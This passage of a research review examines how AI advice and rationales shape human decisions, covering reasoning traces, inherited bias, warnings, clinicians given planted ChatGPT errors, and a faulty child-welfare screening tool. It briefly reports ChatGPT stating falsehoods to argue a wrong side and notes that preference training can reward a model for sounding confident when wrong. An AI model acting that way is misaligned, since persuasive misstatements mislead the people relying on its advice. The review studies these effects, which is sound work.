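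A second possible mechanism is that a rationale can change whether checking seems worth the effort. In an invented case, a doctor would need 20 minutes to correct a wrong diagnosis later. The doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is wrong and expects a check to catch 80% of its mistakes. Checking then saves an average of 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8 minutes, so a three-minute check is worth doing. If a fluent rationale lowers the doctor's estimate of that chance to 10%, the expected saving falls to 1.6 minutes and the doctor skips the check. But if the rationale also points to the line in the laboratory report that shows whether the diagnosis is right, the check may take only one minute and be worth doing again.

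The same person could therefore rely more on wrong advice after reading one rationale and less after reading another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes earlier findings as conflicting, citing studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues and by Bansal's team in which explanations sometimes led to more appropriate use of advice and sometimes to over-reliance. In its own fact-checking experiment, explanations didn't increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. Participants could also look at the evidence, and their comments suggest they often used it to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. The police officers in Selten and colleagues' experiment also trusted advice about equally with and without a short explanation.

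Making evidence available doesn't ensure that people use it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they had sources but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they still got most of these questions wrong, although the sources were genuine and mostly accurate. Even with sources available, adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta's wrong answers from 68% to 77%.

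A rationale may also influence how people read the evidence. In Si and colleagues' experiment, one group saw ten Wikipedia passages and another saw the same passages with ChatGPT's explanation. Both groups spent over two and a half minutes on each claim, compared with one minute for people who saw only the explanation. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, people with the passages alone were right 54% of the time, compared with 43% for people with both. If people went wrong only because they avoided reading, the second group should have done as well as the first. The comparison includes about 70 judgements per group, so the difference could be due to chance.

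The third possible mechanism is that people accept a rationale when its reasons match their own. A doctor who already suspects dengue because of the patient's joint pain may find a rationale about joint pain more convincing than one about a low platelet count, even though the platelet count would be more informative. Researchers can't test this with the questions about South America and similar subjects, because most people leaned towards the wrong answer but may have had quite different reasons from ChatGPT's. They would need to ask people for their reasons first, then randomly give them a rationale that either repeats those reasons or offers new ones for the same answer.

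Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report in *Plausibility as Failure* that people who rated chatbot answers relied more on fluency and form as the tasks became denser. This is consistent with people falling back on appearances when answers are harder to check. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so something other than density could have caused the shift.

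### Showing people the model's reasoning

Many recent models generate a long reasoning trace, a text that works through the problem, before answering. Some developers let users read the trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic typically show a summary. Users may find such text especially convincing because it resembles the notes of a person solving the problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a test of this with 125 high-school graduates and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

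Each person judged whether eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four of them correct, were right or wrong. One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw one of the following: the reasoning trace, a summary of it, another model's after-the-fact argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer. Each group had 25 people, who earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
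|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the only visible effect of showing people a reasoning trace was to raise acceptance of right answers by 15 points. People accepted wrong answers equally often with and without a trace, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept wrong answers too. The argument written afterwards raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4.

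The results are similar for the paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47% for people who saw only the answer and between 41% and 44% for every other group, so by this measure each kind of explanation made people slightly more discerning. All of these differences are uncertain, since each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements and two rates would have to differ by about 14 points to stand out from chance. The experiment therefore can't rule out that traces make wrong answers considerably more persuasive, but it offers no evidence that they do.

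When people said a trace had helped them understand how the AI got its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they said it hadn't helped. Their judgements were less accurate when they said it had helped (56% against 67%). Participants rated the trace after they had judged the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right. The results therefore don't establish that a trace misleads people when it seems clear.

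People also rated only 57% of the real traces as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 83% of the arguments that the other model wrote afterwards, even though those arguments played no part in producing the answer. In earlier interviews by Kim and colleagues, several of the 16 participants likewise took ChatGPT's explanations as a record of how it had found the answer. A doctor who makes this mistake may think they have checked the model's reasoning when they have only read an argument for its conclusion.

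### Arguments for both sides

Showing people the case against an answer as well as the case for it might help them notice a mistake. But if a counter-argument appears every time, its presence is not evidence that the answer is wrong, so readers can learn something only if the arguments for the right answer tend to be better.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, explanations that argued both for and against an answer gave the best results. People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw no explanation, but the 7-point drop for wrong answers could be due to chance.

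Si and colleagues found a clearer benefit, but also a drawback, when they showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side, without a verdict. On claims where ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was wrong, people's accuracy rose from 35% with that explanation to 56% with both arguments. On claims where it was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. The 21-point gain and 14-point loss would cancel out if the one-sided explanations were wrong 40% of the time. They were wrong 22% of the time, so people were more accurate overall with the one-sided explanations.

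Part of that loss may come from hiding the verdict. People who see only two arguments have to pick a side themselves, whereas Palod and colleagues' participants still knew which answer the model had given. An experiment that showed both arguments with and without the verdict could measure how much of the loss comes from hiding it.

ChatGPT also sometimes stated falsehoods when arguing for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers by number of wins, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT supported the claim by simply stating that he ranked third, which misled some people. In other cases, its argument for the wrong side ended up supporting the right one, which revealed the answer. In 27% of the comments, people said they had followed the answer that both arguments supported. A more capable model might remove that clue by arguing the wrong side more skilfully.

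Bansal and colleagues tried a compromise in which the AI explained only its top answer when its confidence was high and its top two answers when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less on the low-confidence cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, probably because doubting the AI's answer only helps people who can find a better one.

### When the wording does the work

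A rationale can also mislead through what it emphasises, even if every statement in it is true. For example, a doctor might choose a treatment described as helping 70% of patients but reject the same treatment described as failing 30%. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) use the term "rhetorical misalignment" for cases where the way a model presents information leads people to worse decisions than a rational reader would make with the same information.

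In one experiment, 162 people with self-reported medical training answered questions from the United States medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. Averaged across the models, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.8% of all trials. One such trial involved a question about a patient who had earwax but no trouble hearing. The model's analysis mentioned that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, and the participant gave up the right answer because of that possibility.

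Few of these changes can be confidently attributed to wording. Among people who started with the right answer, 10.3% switched to a wrong one when the model's answer was wrong, but 5.6% did so when it was right. Some of the second group may have reacted to a misleading emphasis, and others may have had second thoughts or misread the text. In 59% of the comments the researchers classified, participants said they had deferred to the AI as a reliable source, which they might have done however the analysis was worded. To isolate the effect of the wording, the researchers would have had to give some people a neutral version of the same analysis.

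Cheng and colleagues did try to hold the information fixed, but they used simulated readers. They gave the eight models the same list of facts about each question and had each write an analysis. DeepSeek-V3.1 then answered the questions from each analysis twice, once with instructions to reason rationally and once with instructions to show human biases. With analyses by GPT-5.1, its accuracy was 92.3% under the rational instructions and 91.9% under the biased ones. With analyses by Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, its accuracy was 80.1% and 74.0%, respectively.

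The researchers take the gap as proof that language alone can affect decisions, but it may partly reflect how a biased reader copes with missing information. The rational reader's accuracy ranged from 75% to 94% depending on which model had written the analysis, and it should have been the same for all of them if the analyses had differed only in wording. The smaller models probably left out or garbled some of the facts. The biased reader was also a model told to be biased, and people may be biased in other ways or to a different degree.

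The same study offers some evidence on whether training on human approval makes a model's wrong advice more persuasive. Such training can reward a model for sounding confident when it is wrong. Palod and colleagues suggest that it is one reason arguments written by language models seem so satisfying, but they didn't test this.

Cheng and colleagues included two versions of the same small Llama model, one trained on example answers and one trained further on preferences between answers. Both were right about half the time. People abandoned a right answer in 6.6% of trials with the first version and 3.2% with the second, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Those percentages work out to only about ten trials and five trials, so the difference may be due to chance. In tests with simulated readers, the gap between the rational reader and the biased reader shrank after preference training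 in three of four model families and grew in the fourth. A more direct test would have both versions argue for the same wrong answers and count how many people each one convinced.

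## Experiments that take the adviser away

Suppose a doctor works with the outbreak tool for a year and then moves to a clinic that doesn't have it. If the doctor still overdiagnoses dengue there, the doctor has inherited the tool's bias. Inherited bias is a bias that a person picks up from an adviser and shows in later unaided judgements. If people do inherit bias, switching off a faulty tool won't undo all of its harm.

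Glickman and Sharot found that people's first answers grew more biased while they worked with a biased network, but they measured those answers with the network still in place.

### A disease made of coloured cells

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) took the adviser away in experiments on an invented disease. Participants saw pictures of tissue samples, each made of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether each sample was positive or negative. The share of dark cells was 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% or 80%. A majority of dark cells meant "positive" for half of the participants and "negative" for the other half. Participants had to pass a practice round before they could start.

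People in the assisted group then classified 60 samples, ten of each kind, with a supposed AI system's label above each one. The labels were right except on the ten samples with 40% dark cells, which the system labelled as if most of their cells were dark. A control group classified the same samples without labels.

The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, did not test them after the AI's help was removed. On average, assisted students misclassified 2.2 of the ten samples with 40% dark cells, compared with 0.7 for the control group, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. This shows that people followed wrong labels, but not that they kept the bias.

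In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online then classified 25 more samples, all without labels. In the third, 197 people classified 40 samples with labels and 40 without, and one group started with the labels while the other started without them. The table gives the error rates for samples with 40% dark cells.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Assisted, then alone | 35% | 18% |
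| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | Assisted, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then assisted | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, people made fewer of these errors after losing the labels, but still more than three times as many as people who had never had labels. In the third, the drop in errors after the labels disappeared was small and not statistically significant. Vicente and Matute had also expected that working alone first would protect people, but the error rate of those who did so still rose from 7% to 37% once the labels appeared.

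People varied widely around these averages. In the assisted phase of the second experiment, individual error rates had a standard deviation of 39 points. If everyone had been equally likely to follow a wrong label, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 15 points. Some people must have followed most of the wrong labels, while others followed few or none.

### Why carelessness doesn't explain the errors

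In the second phase of the second experiment, formerly assisted people misclassified 18% of the samples with 40% dark cells and only 2% of those with 60%. In the third experiment, the figures were 33% and 1%. If working with the labels had only made people look less closely, they would also have misclassified samples with 60% dark cells, which are as close to an even split as those with 40%.

The unaided phases also included samples with exactly half dark cells, which have no right answer and which the AI had never labelled. The table shows how often people in the third experiment gave each kind of sample the label for "mostly dark" when they worked alone.

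| Dark cells | People who hadn't yet seen the AI's labels | People who had worked with the AI | AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 5% | Mostly light |
| 40% | 7% | 33% | Mostly dark |
| 50% | 53% | 74% | None |
| 60% | 96% | 99% | Mostly dark |

The AI's labels match a consistent rule that calls a sample "mostly dark" whenever more than about 35% of its cells are dark. People who had worked with the AI seem to have moved their own threshold towards that one. This explains why their errors were concentrated on samples that were 40% dark, why they rarely made mistakes at 30% or 60%, and why they leaned towards "mostly dark" on evenly split samples. On the evenly split samples, the groups differed by 0.61 standard deviations, and by 0.37 in the second experiment.

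Vicente and Matute considered another explanation, that people needed time to start paying attention again after the labels disappeared. They point out that errors would then have declined steadily over the unaided phase, but this didn't happen in the third experiment.

People may also have learned how common each label was, rather than where the dividing line lay. In the second experiment, the AI labelled 40 of 60 samples "mostly dark", although only 30 were. Someone who remembered that the label was common might use it whenever they were unsure. Both explanations count as inherited bias, but they call for different remedies. Telling people the true frequency might correct a mistaken belief about how common the label is without correcting a misplaced dividing line.

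### Medical students and the AI as mentor

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave the same task to 86 medical students, who might be more careful with it because it resembles their future work. Half of them first saw the AI's labels. These students misclassified 35% of the samples with 40% dark cells while they had the labels, and 26% when they then worked alone. The control group misclassified 1% in both phases. Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions, was 1.03 in the first phase and 0.88 in the second, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Students who had worked with the AI also called 76% of the evenly split samples "mostly dark", compared with 39% for the control group.

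The paper's title refers to the hope that people can learn good habits from an AI by working alongside it. The results hint at this. When working alone, students who had used the AI made almost no errors on the other samples, while the control group made errors on 2% of them. The effect is small (h = 0.15), and the test apparently treats every judgement as independent, although each student made many. Two or three inattentive students in the control group could have produced the difference.

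Working with the AI raised later errors by 25 points on one kind of sample and lowered them by about 2 points on the others. If the 2-point benefit is real, a person could inherit a bias and still become more accurate overall, as long as the first kind made up less than about 7% of the cases in practice. The bias would then not show up in overall accuracy.

The students received no feedback on their answers during either phase. Real trainees eventually learn how some of their patients fared, which might correct an inherited bias. But the students most affected had little reason to suspect a bias. Those who made more errors on the samples with 40% dark cells when working alone tended to think the AI had been more helpful (correlation 0.63).

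### Inheriting a bias is different from losing a skill

People who rely on a tool for a long time may also get worse at doing the task without it, which researchers call deskilling. For example, drivers who always use satellite navigation may forget how to read a map. Deskilling and inherited bias both produce more errors once the tool is gone, but the errors follow different patterns. In an invented example, a doctor sees 100 patients with dengue and 100 without it.

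| Doctor | Dengue cases found | False alarms | Total dengue diagnoses | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using a tool | 80 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| After losing skill | 70 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| After inheriting a bias towards dengue | 90 | 35 | 125 | 45 |

The doctor who has lost skill makes more errors of both kinds but still diagnoses dengue in the right number of patients. The doctor who has inherited a bias can still tell the two groups of patients apart as well as before, but diagnoses dengue on weaker evidence. That doctor makes fewer errors than the deskilled one but is more biased.

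Lost skill and inherited bias can also have different causes. A perfectly accurate tool has no bias to pass on, but a doctor who always defers to it could still lose the ability to work alone. Practice might restore that skill, but it wouldn't necessarily remove an inherited bias, because the doctor could keep practising the wrong rule.

The tissue experiments are good evidence of inherited bias because almost all the extra errors were of the kind the AI made. They provide little evidence about deskilling, because most adults can already compare two colours and are unlikely to lose that skill during a short online experiment.

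### Do warnings protect people?

Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) tested in three further experiments whether warning people that an AI makes mistakes reduces inherited bias. In the first, 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was about 17%. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but got no help from the AI.

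The table shows error rates on the samples that the AI always labelled wrongly, which had 40% dark cells in the first experiment and 60% in the others. Everyone worked without the AI in the second phase.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | No information | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
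| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning, never assisted | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment gives only weak evidence for Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stating the risk of error is better than stating the accuracy, although the averages point that way. In the last five assisted trials with the mislabelled samples, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group, while the "80% correct" group did not. That doesn't establish a difference between the two wordings, and the direct comparison between them was not significant (p = 0.997). In the unaided phase, the two groups differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would take well over 200 people per group to detect reliably.

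Information itself had a modest effect. In the first experiment, the partial eta-squared for the difference among the three groups was 0.043, so group membership accounted for about 4% of the variation in errors that other factors in the analysis did not explain. In the second, it was 0.039, equivalent to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between warned and unwarned people.

In the third experiment, the partial eta-squared was much larger, at 0.145, but mainly because one group never had the AI. The warning hardly helped while the AI was on. Warned people misclassified 32% of the critical samples, significantly more than the 4% misclassified by people who worked alone.

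The unaided results of the third experiment are harder to interpret. Vicente and Matute report that unwarned people still made significantly more errors than people who had never had assistance, and that warned people did not (p = 0.485). They take this as a sign that the warning prevented people from reproducing the AI's errors. But that p-value includes a strict correction for comparing every group with every other in each block of trials, and without the correction it would be about 0.04. The error rate was 6% for people who had never had assistance, 15% for warned people and 24% for unwarned people, so the best estimate is that the warning removed half of the inherited errors.

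In all three experiments, people who had been warned made fewer errors when working unaided than people who had not. This consistency is more convincing than any one of the comparisons alone. But in the first two experiments, the warnings made no significant difference to how people classified evenly split samples.

One reason for the limited effect may be that the warnings mentioned the risk of errors but not where to expect them. In the first experiment, the uninformed group estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the truth than either informed group, yet it inherited the most errors. In the third experiment of 2023, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes. A person can know that a tool is wrong one time in six without knowing that it is always wrong about the same kind of sample. A warning attached to that kind of sample, like the outlier warnings that DosSantos DiSorbo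 and colleagues tested, might work better.

### When the AI's bias opposed people's own

The third warning experiment may also include accidental cancellation. People who never had the AI made more mistakes on samples with 40% dark cells (13% in the second phase) than on those with 60% (6%), so they leaned towards "mostly dark" by 7 percentage points. Dark cells may stand out more. The AI in this experiment leaned the other way, labelling samples with 60% dark cells as mostly light.

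| Group, working alone | Errors at 40% dark | Errors at 60% dark | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never assisted | 13% | 6% | 7 points towards dark |
| Warned, formerly assisted | 8% | 15% | 7 points towards light |
| Unwarned, formerly assisted | 6% | 24% | 18 points towards light |

The AI's bias reversed people's own lean. Warned people ended up as biased as those who had never used the AI, but in the opposite direction, and unwarned people ended up even more biased. Earlier experiments with the same task found no such lean in people who worked alone, so part of the 13% may be chance. If the pattern holds, a tool with the opposite bias could permanently correct a person's habits, but only if it shifted them by the right amount.

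### Inherited confidence and drifting criteria

People can also adopt an adviser's confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's displayed confidence and stayed aligned when they later decided alone. Real-time feedback reduced the alignment.

Counting errors wouldn't reveal a rise in confidence if people's decisions stayed the same. But a doctor who has become too sure of a diagnosis, like the one whose chat model kept agreeing, may skip the blood test that would have corrected it. For a doctor who had been too hesitant, the added confidence could be an improvement.

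A case at SickKids, a children's hospital, suggests that clinicians' criteria can drift towards a model's even before anyone uses it for treatment. Kwong and colleagues describe it in the case report *When the Model Trains You* (2024). The model, which predicts whether a child's swollen kidney (hydronephrosis) results from an obstruction, was in a silent trial, in which researchers run a model on real patients without letting it influence their care. According to the hospital's own account, *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, a nurse practitioner named Rickard began to anticipate the model's predictions during the trial. Over three years, the share of children with hydronephrosis whom she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

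It isn't clear that the model's output caused the change. *The silent trial* reports that the clinical team didn't see the model's predictions during an early test in 2020. SickKids distinguishes between clinicians who absorb a model's criteria from its inputs and outputs and those who develop an intuition while collecting and labelling the data. Rickard might have learned from the data alone. A case report also has no comparison group, so her referrals might have fallen anyway, for example because of new guidelines or milder cases.

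The hospital considers the change beneficial because it spared children an invasive test. This is plausible, but the fall in scans isn't enough to confirm it without a count of missed obstructions. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that the team was moving on to clinical trials. If clinicians in a trial's control group have already picked up the model's criteria, the trial will underestimate how much the model changes care.

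### Training people out of their own bias

If people can pick up a bias from an AI's labels, an AI might also help them lose one. In *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024) tested this with 99 people they had selected for biased judgements. Most played a landlord who judged from a profile whether an applicant had a high income, and the rest played a credit examiner. Yang and colleagues measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable judgements. A landlord who predicted high incomes for 25.4% of White applicants and 12.2% of others would score 0.132. High incomes were equally common in both groups, so a landlord could be fair by this measure without losing accuracy.

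The system fitted a simple statistical model to a person's judgements to estimate how much weight they gave to age, race, occupation and so on. It then fitted a second model to the same judgements with a penalty for unfairness. The person saw both sets of criteria side by side, along with examples of applicants they should have judged differently. A comparison group saw only their own rates for the two groups of applicants. After five rounds, everyone judged 100 profiles without help.

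Unfairness fell for many people in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The elaborate guidance has therefore not been shown to reduce unfairness more than showing people two percentages. It did more than the percentages to make people reconsider what fairness requires, but 9 of the 49 people who received it were less sure afterward what fairness meant.

Some of the improvement in both groups may come from how Yang and colleagues chose participants. They admitted only people who scored at least 0.03 on a first test of 100 profiles. Suppose a landlord picked 20 applicants at random from a pool of 100, of whom 37 were White. The landlord would reach 0.03 by luck more than a quarter of the time, but would average zero on a second test. The participants weren't choosing at random, but luck probably raised some of their first scores too. A group that took both tests with no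 feedback in between would have shown how much of the fall in scores to expect without training.

This kind of guidance could also teach people a new bias. One participant objected that the supposedly fair criteria treated coming from Taiwan as a sign of high income and from the United States as a sign of low income. A model can equalise the rates for White and non-White applicants by relying on country of origin, and a person who learned that rule would judge individuals unfairly by where they come from.

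### Which comparison identifies a lasting effect

Comparing people who have just lost an algorithm's help with people who never had it shows any lasting effect of that help. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call this difference the "skilling effect" in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. In the second tissue experiment of 2023, formerly assisted people misclassified 18% of the critical samples and never-assisted people misclassified 5%, a skilling effect of 13 extra errors per 100 critical samples.

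Comparisons that lack a control group that never used the AI can mislead. The assisted group's error rate fell from 35% to 18% when the labels disappeared, which looks like a recovery unless the reader knows that the control group's rate was 5%. A design that switches the AI on and off at random for each decision has a related problem, because people carry what they learned from assisted cases into the unassisted ones. If such a design produced the same rates, 35% with the AI and 18% without it, the AI would appear to add 17 percentage points of error, although it added 29 compared with people who had never used it. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use.

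Some researchers interpret a negative skilling effect, meaning worse decisions after assistance ends, as a sign of deskilling, and they say evidence for deskilling is only beginning to emerge. But inherited bias would also make decisions worse, so a negative skilling effect alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

| Study | When people decided alone | Never-assisted group at the same stage |
|---|---|---|
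| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second experiment | Right after 60 assisted samples | Yes |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third experiment | Right after 40 assisted samples | No |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students | Right after 60 assisted samples | Yes |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, first and second experiments | Right after 60 assisted samples | No |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment | Right after 60 assisted samples | Yes |
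| Yang and colleagues | Right after five rounds of guidance | No |
| Rickard's referrals, as described by SickKids | During three years of practice | No |

Three experiments therefore have the right comparison group, and all three found inherited bias, but they measured it within minutes. The third experiment of 2026 took about 13 minutes, including the instructions and both phases. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term", but these experiments can't establish that, and the one case that covers years has no comparison group.

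A bias learned in ten minutes might fade by the next day, while one learned over a year of practice might last much longer. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that could help settle this. Some participants always have the algorithm, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Wang and Baiocchi's formula for the skilling effect uses participants' decisions at the moment they lose the algorithm. If researchers also followed those participants for weeks afterwards and compared them with the never-assisted group, they could see how quickly an inherited bias fades, and whether it fades at all without feedback.

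## Evidence from working professionals and deployed tools

Most of the people in the experiments so far were new to the task, and their decisions could not harm patients. Professionals have years of practice and real responsibilities, so they may reject bad advice more often, but they may also reject good advice.

In 2023, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), they attributed this to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and neglecting the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

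These mistakes have opposite effects. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output, taken alone, favours pneumonia by a factor of 9. If the output reflects something the radiologist missed, the odds should rise to 9 to 4, a chance of 69%. If it mostly reflects the shadow the radiologist already counted, it might multiply the odds by only 3, for a chance of 43%.

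A radiologist who ignores the overlap starts from a factor of 9 in both cases. If they also give the AI half its proper weight (a β of 0.5 in Rastogi and colleagues' formula), they multiply the odds by the square root of 9, which is 3, and reach a probability of 43%. That is correct when the evidence overlaps but much too low when it doesn't, which is when the AI has the most to add.

The finding about average performance is not evidence that the biases compounded or cancelled. A shift in the direction of the radiologists' errors could have gone unnoticed, as one would have in the moving-dots experiment.

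### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Other radiologists followed an AI too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

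| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Some of their trust in the tool was reasonable. Someone who has no idea how accurate a tool is and then sees it get ten cases right should expect it to be right about 92% of the time. This tool was right on only 70% of the next 40 mammograms and wrong on the other 12. Because the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, we can't tell from it how many of those 12 the radiologists would have misjudged alone.

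In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with an AI's findings and once without. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% with the AI. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

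The inexperienced readers already suspected something in more than a third of these readings, and the AI's false alarms raised that to about three-quarters, so the human and AI biases compounded on these scans. Whether the readers became more biased overall also depends on how many real aneurysms they missed with and without the AI. With nine readers spread over three levels of experience, one unusually confident person could account for much of the difference between levels.

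A tool's effect can vary with the patient as well as the doctor. In an invented case, doctors working alone correctly diagnose 50% of rashes on light skin and 45% on dark skin. A tool raises these figures to 70% and 58%. Both groups benefit, but the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 12. An average over all patients would show only the improvement. Researchers have to compare diagnosis across skin tones to find the growing gap, as Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) set out to do in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*.

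### Physicians who got planted errors from ChatGPT

A language model can give a doctor a list of diagnoses with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using language models critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

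Physicians who got the unaltered recommendations put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who got planted errors in three cases. Both groups had the same recommendations for the other three cases. If the whole 14-point difference came from the altered cases, accuracy on those fell by about 29 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably larger among physicians who read the recommendations.

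Everyone in this trial had access to ChatGPT, so it can't show that the flawed version left physicians worse off than they would have been without a model. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* comes closer to that comparison. Lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased responses from the model markedly reduced the improvement, but that doesn't mean they did harm.

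*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy for automation bias on 72 physicians, with errors planted in the ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations they saw. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal and an accuracy rating. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

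The result may not carry over to a model's own mistakes. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. But Kim, Garg and colleagues showed that language models often share errors that arise naturally. If a case misled all four models, the traffic light would be green even though the recommendation was wrong.

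### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Workers decide whether to investigate each report, or "screen it in." In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns hundreds of administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" screen-in, and a worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

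For some time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the tool, often zeros in place of real values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study how workers responded to wrong scores. For 27,575 records of children, they recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores workers saw.

Workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its arrival, but they chose different ones. Among cases that deserved the "mandatory" mark, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They didn't follow the tool blindly, though, investigating 66% of the cases it marked as mandatory and 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

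Workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the children whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the children investigated, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15% of the rest. When the displayed score was too high, workers reacted clearly only at the top of the scale.

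De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers could recognise many of the mistakes. Workers may instead have given the score only modest weight. They had heard the call and could read the records that the tool should have used. A worker who relied mainly on those records would agree with the corrected score more than with the displayed one, even without noticing the error. Either way, workers protected families from some of the tool's errors by using their own information.

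Human review didn't remove the tool's influence. Workers still investigated 57% of the children whom the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. Nobody knows how many they would have investigated without the mark, because De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't recreate the faulty scores for the period before the tool and so had no unaided judgements for comparison. The study is good evidence that people can limit the damage from a faulty tool, but it can't show whether the tool's errors compounded anyone's bias.

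More experienced radiologists were better protected, but a follow-up study of the hotline, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated better for the errors. This may be because even a new hotline worker could find the corrective information on a screen or in a phone call, whereas recognising a healthy artery on a scan takes years of practice.

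### The racial gap in Allegheny County

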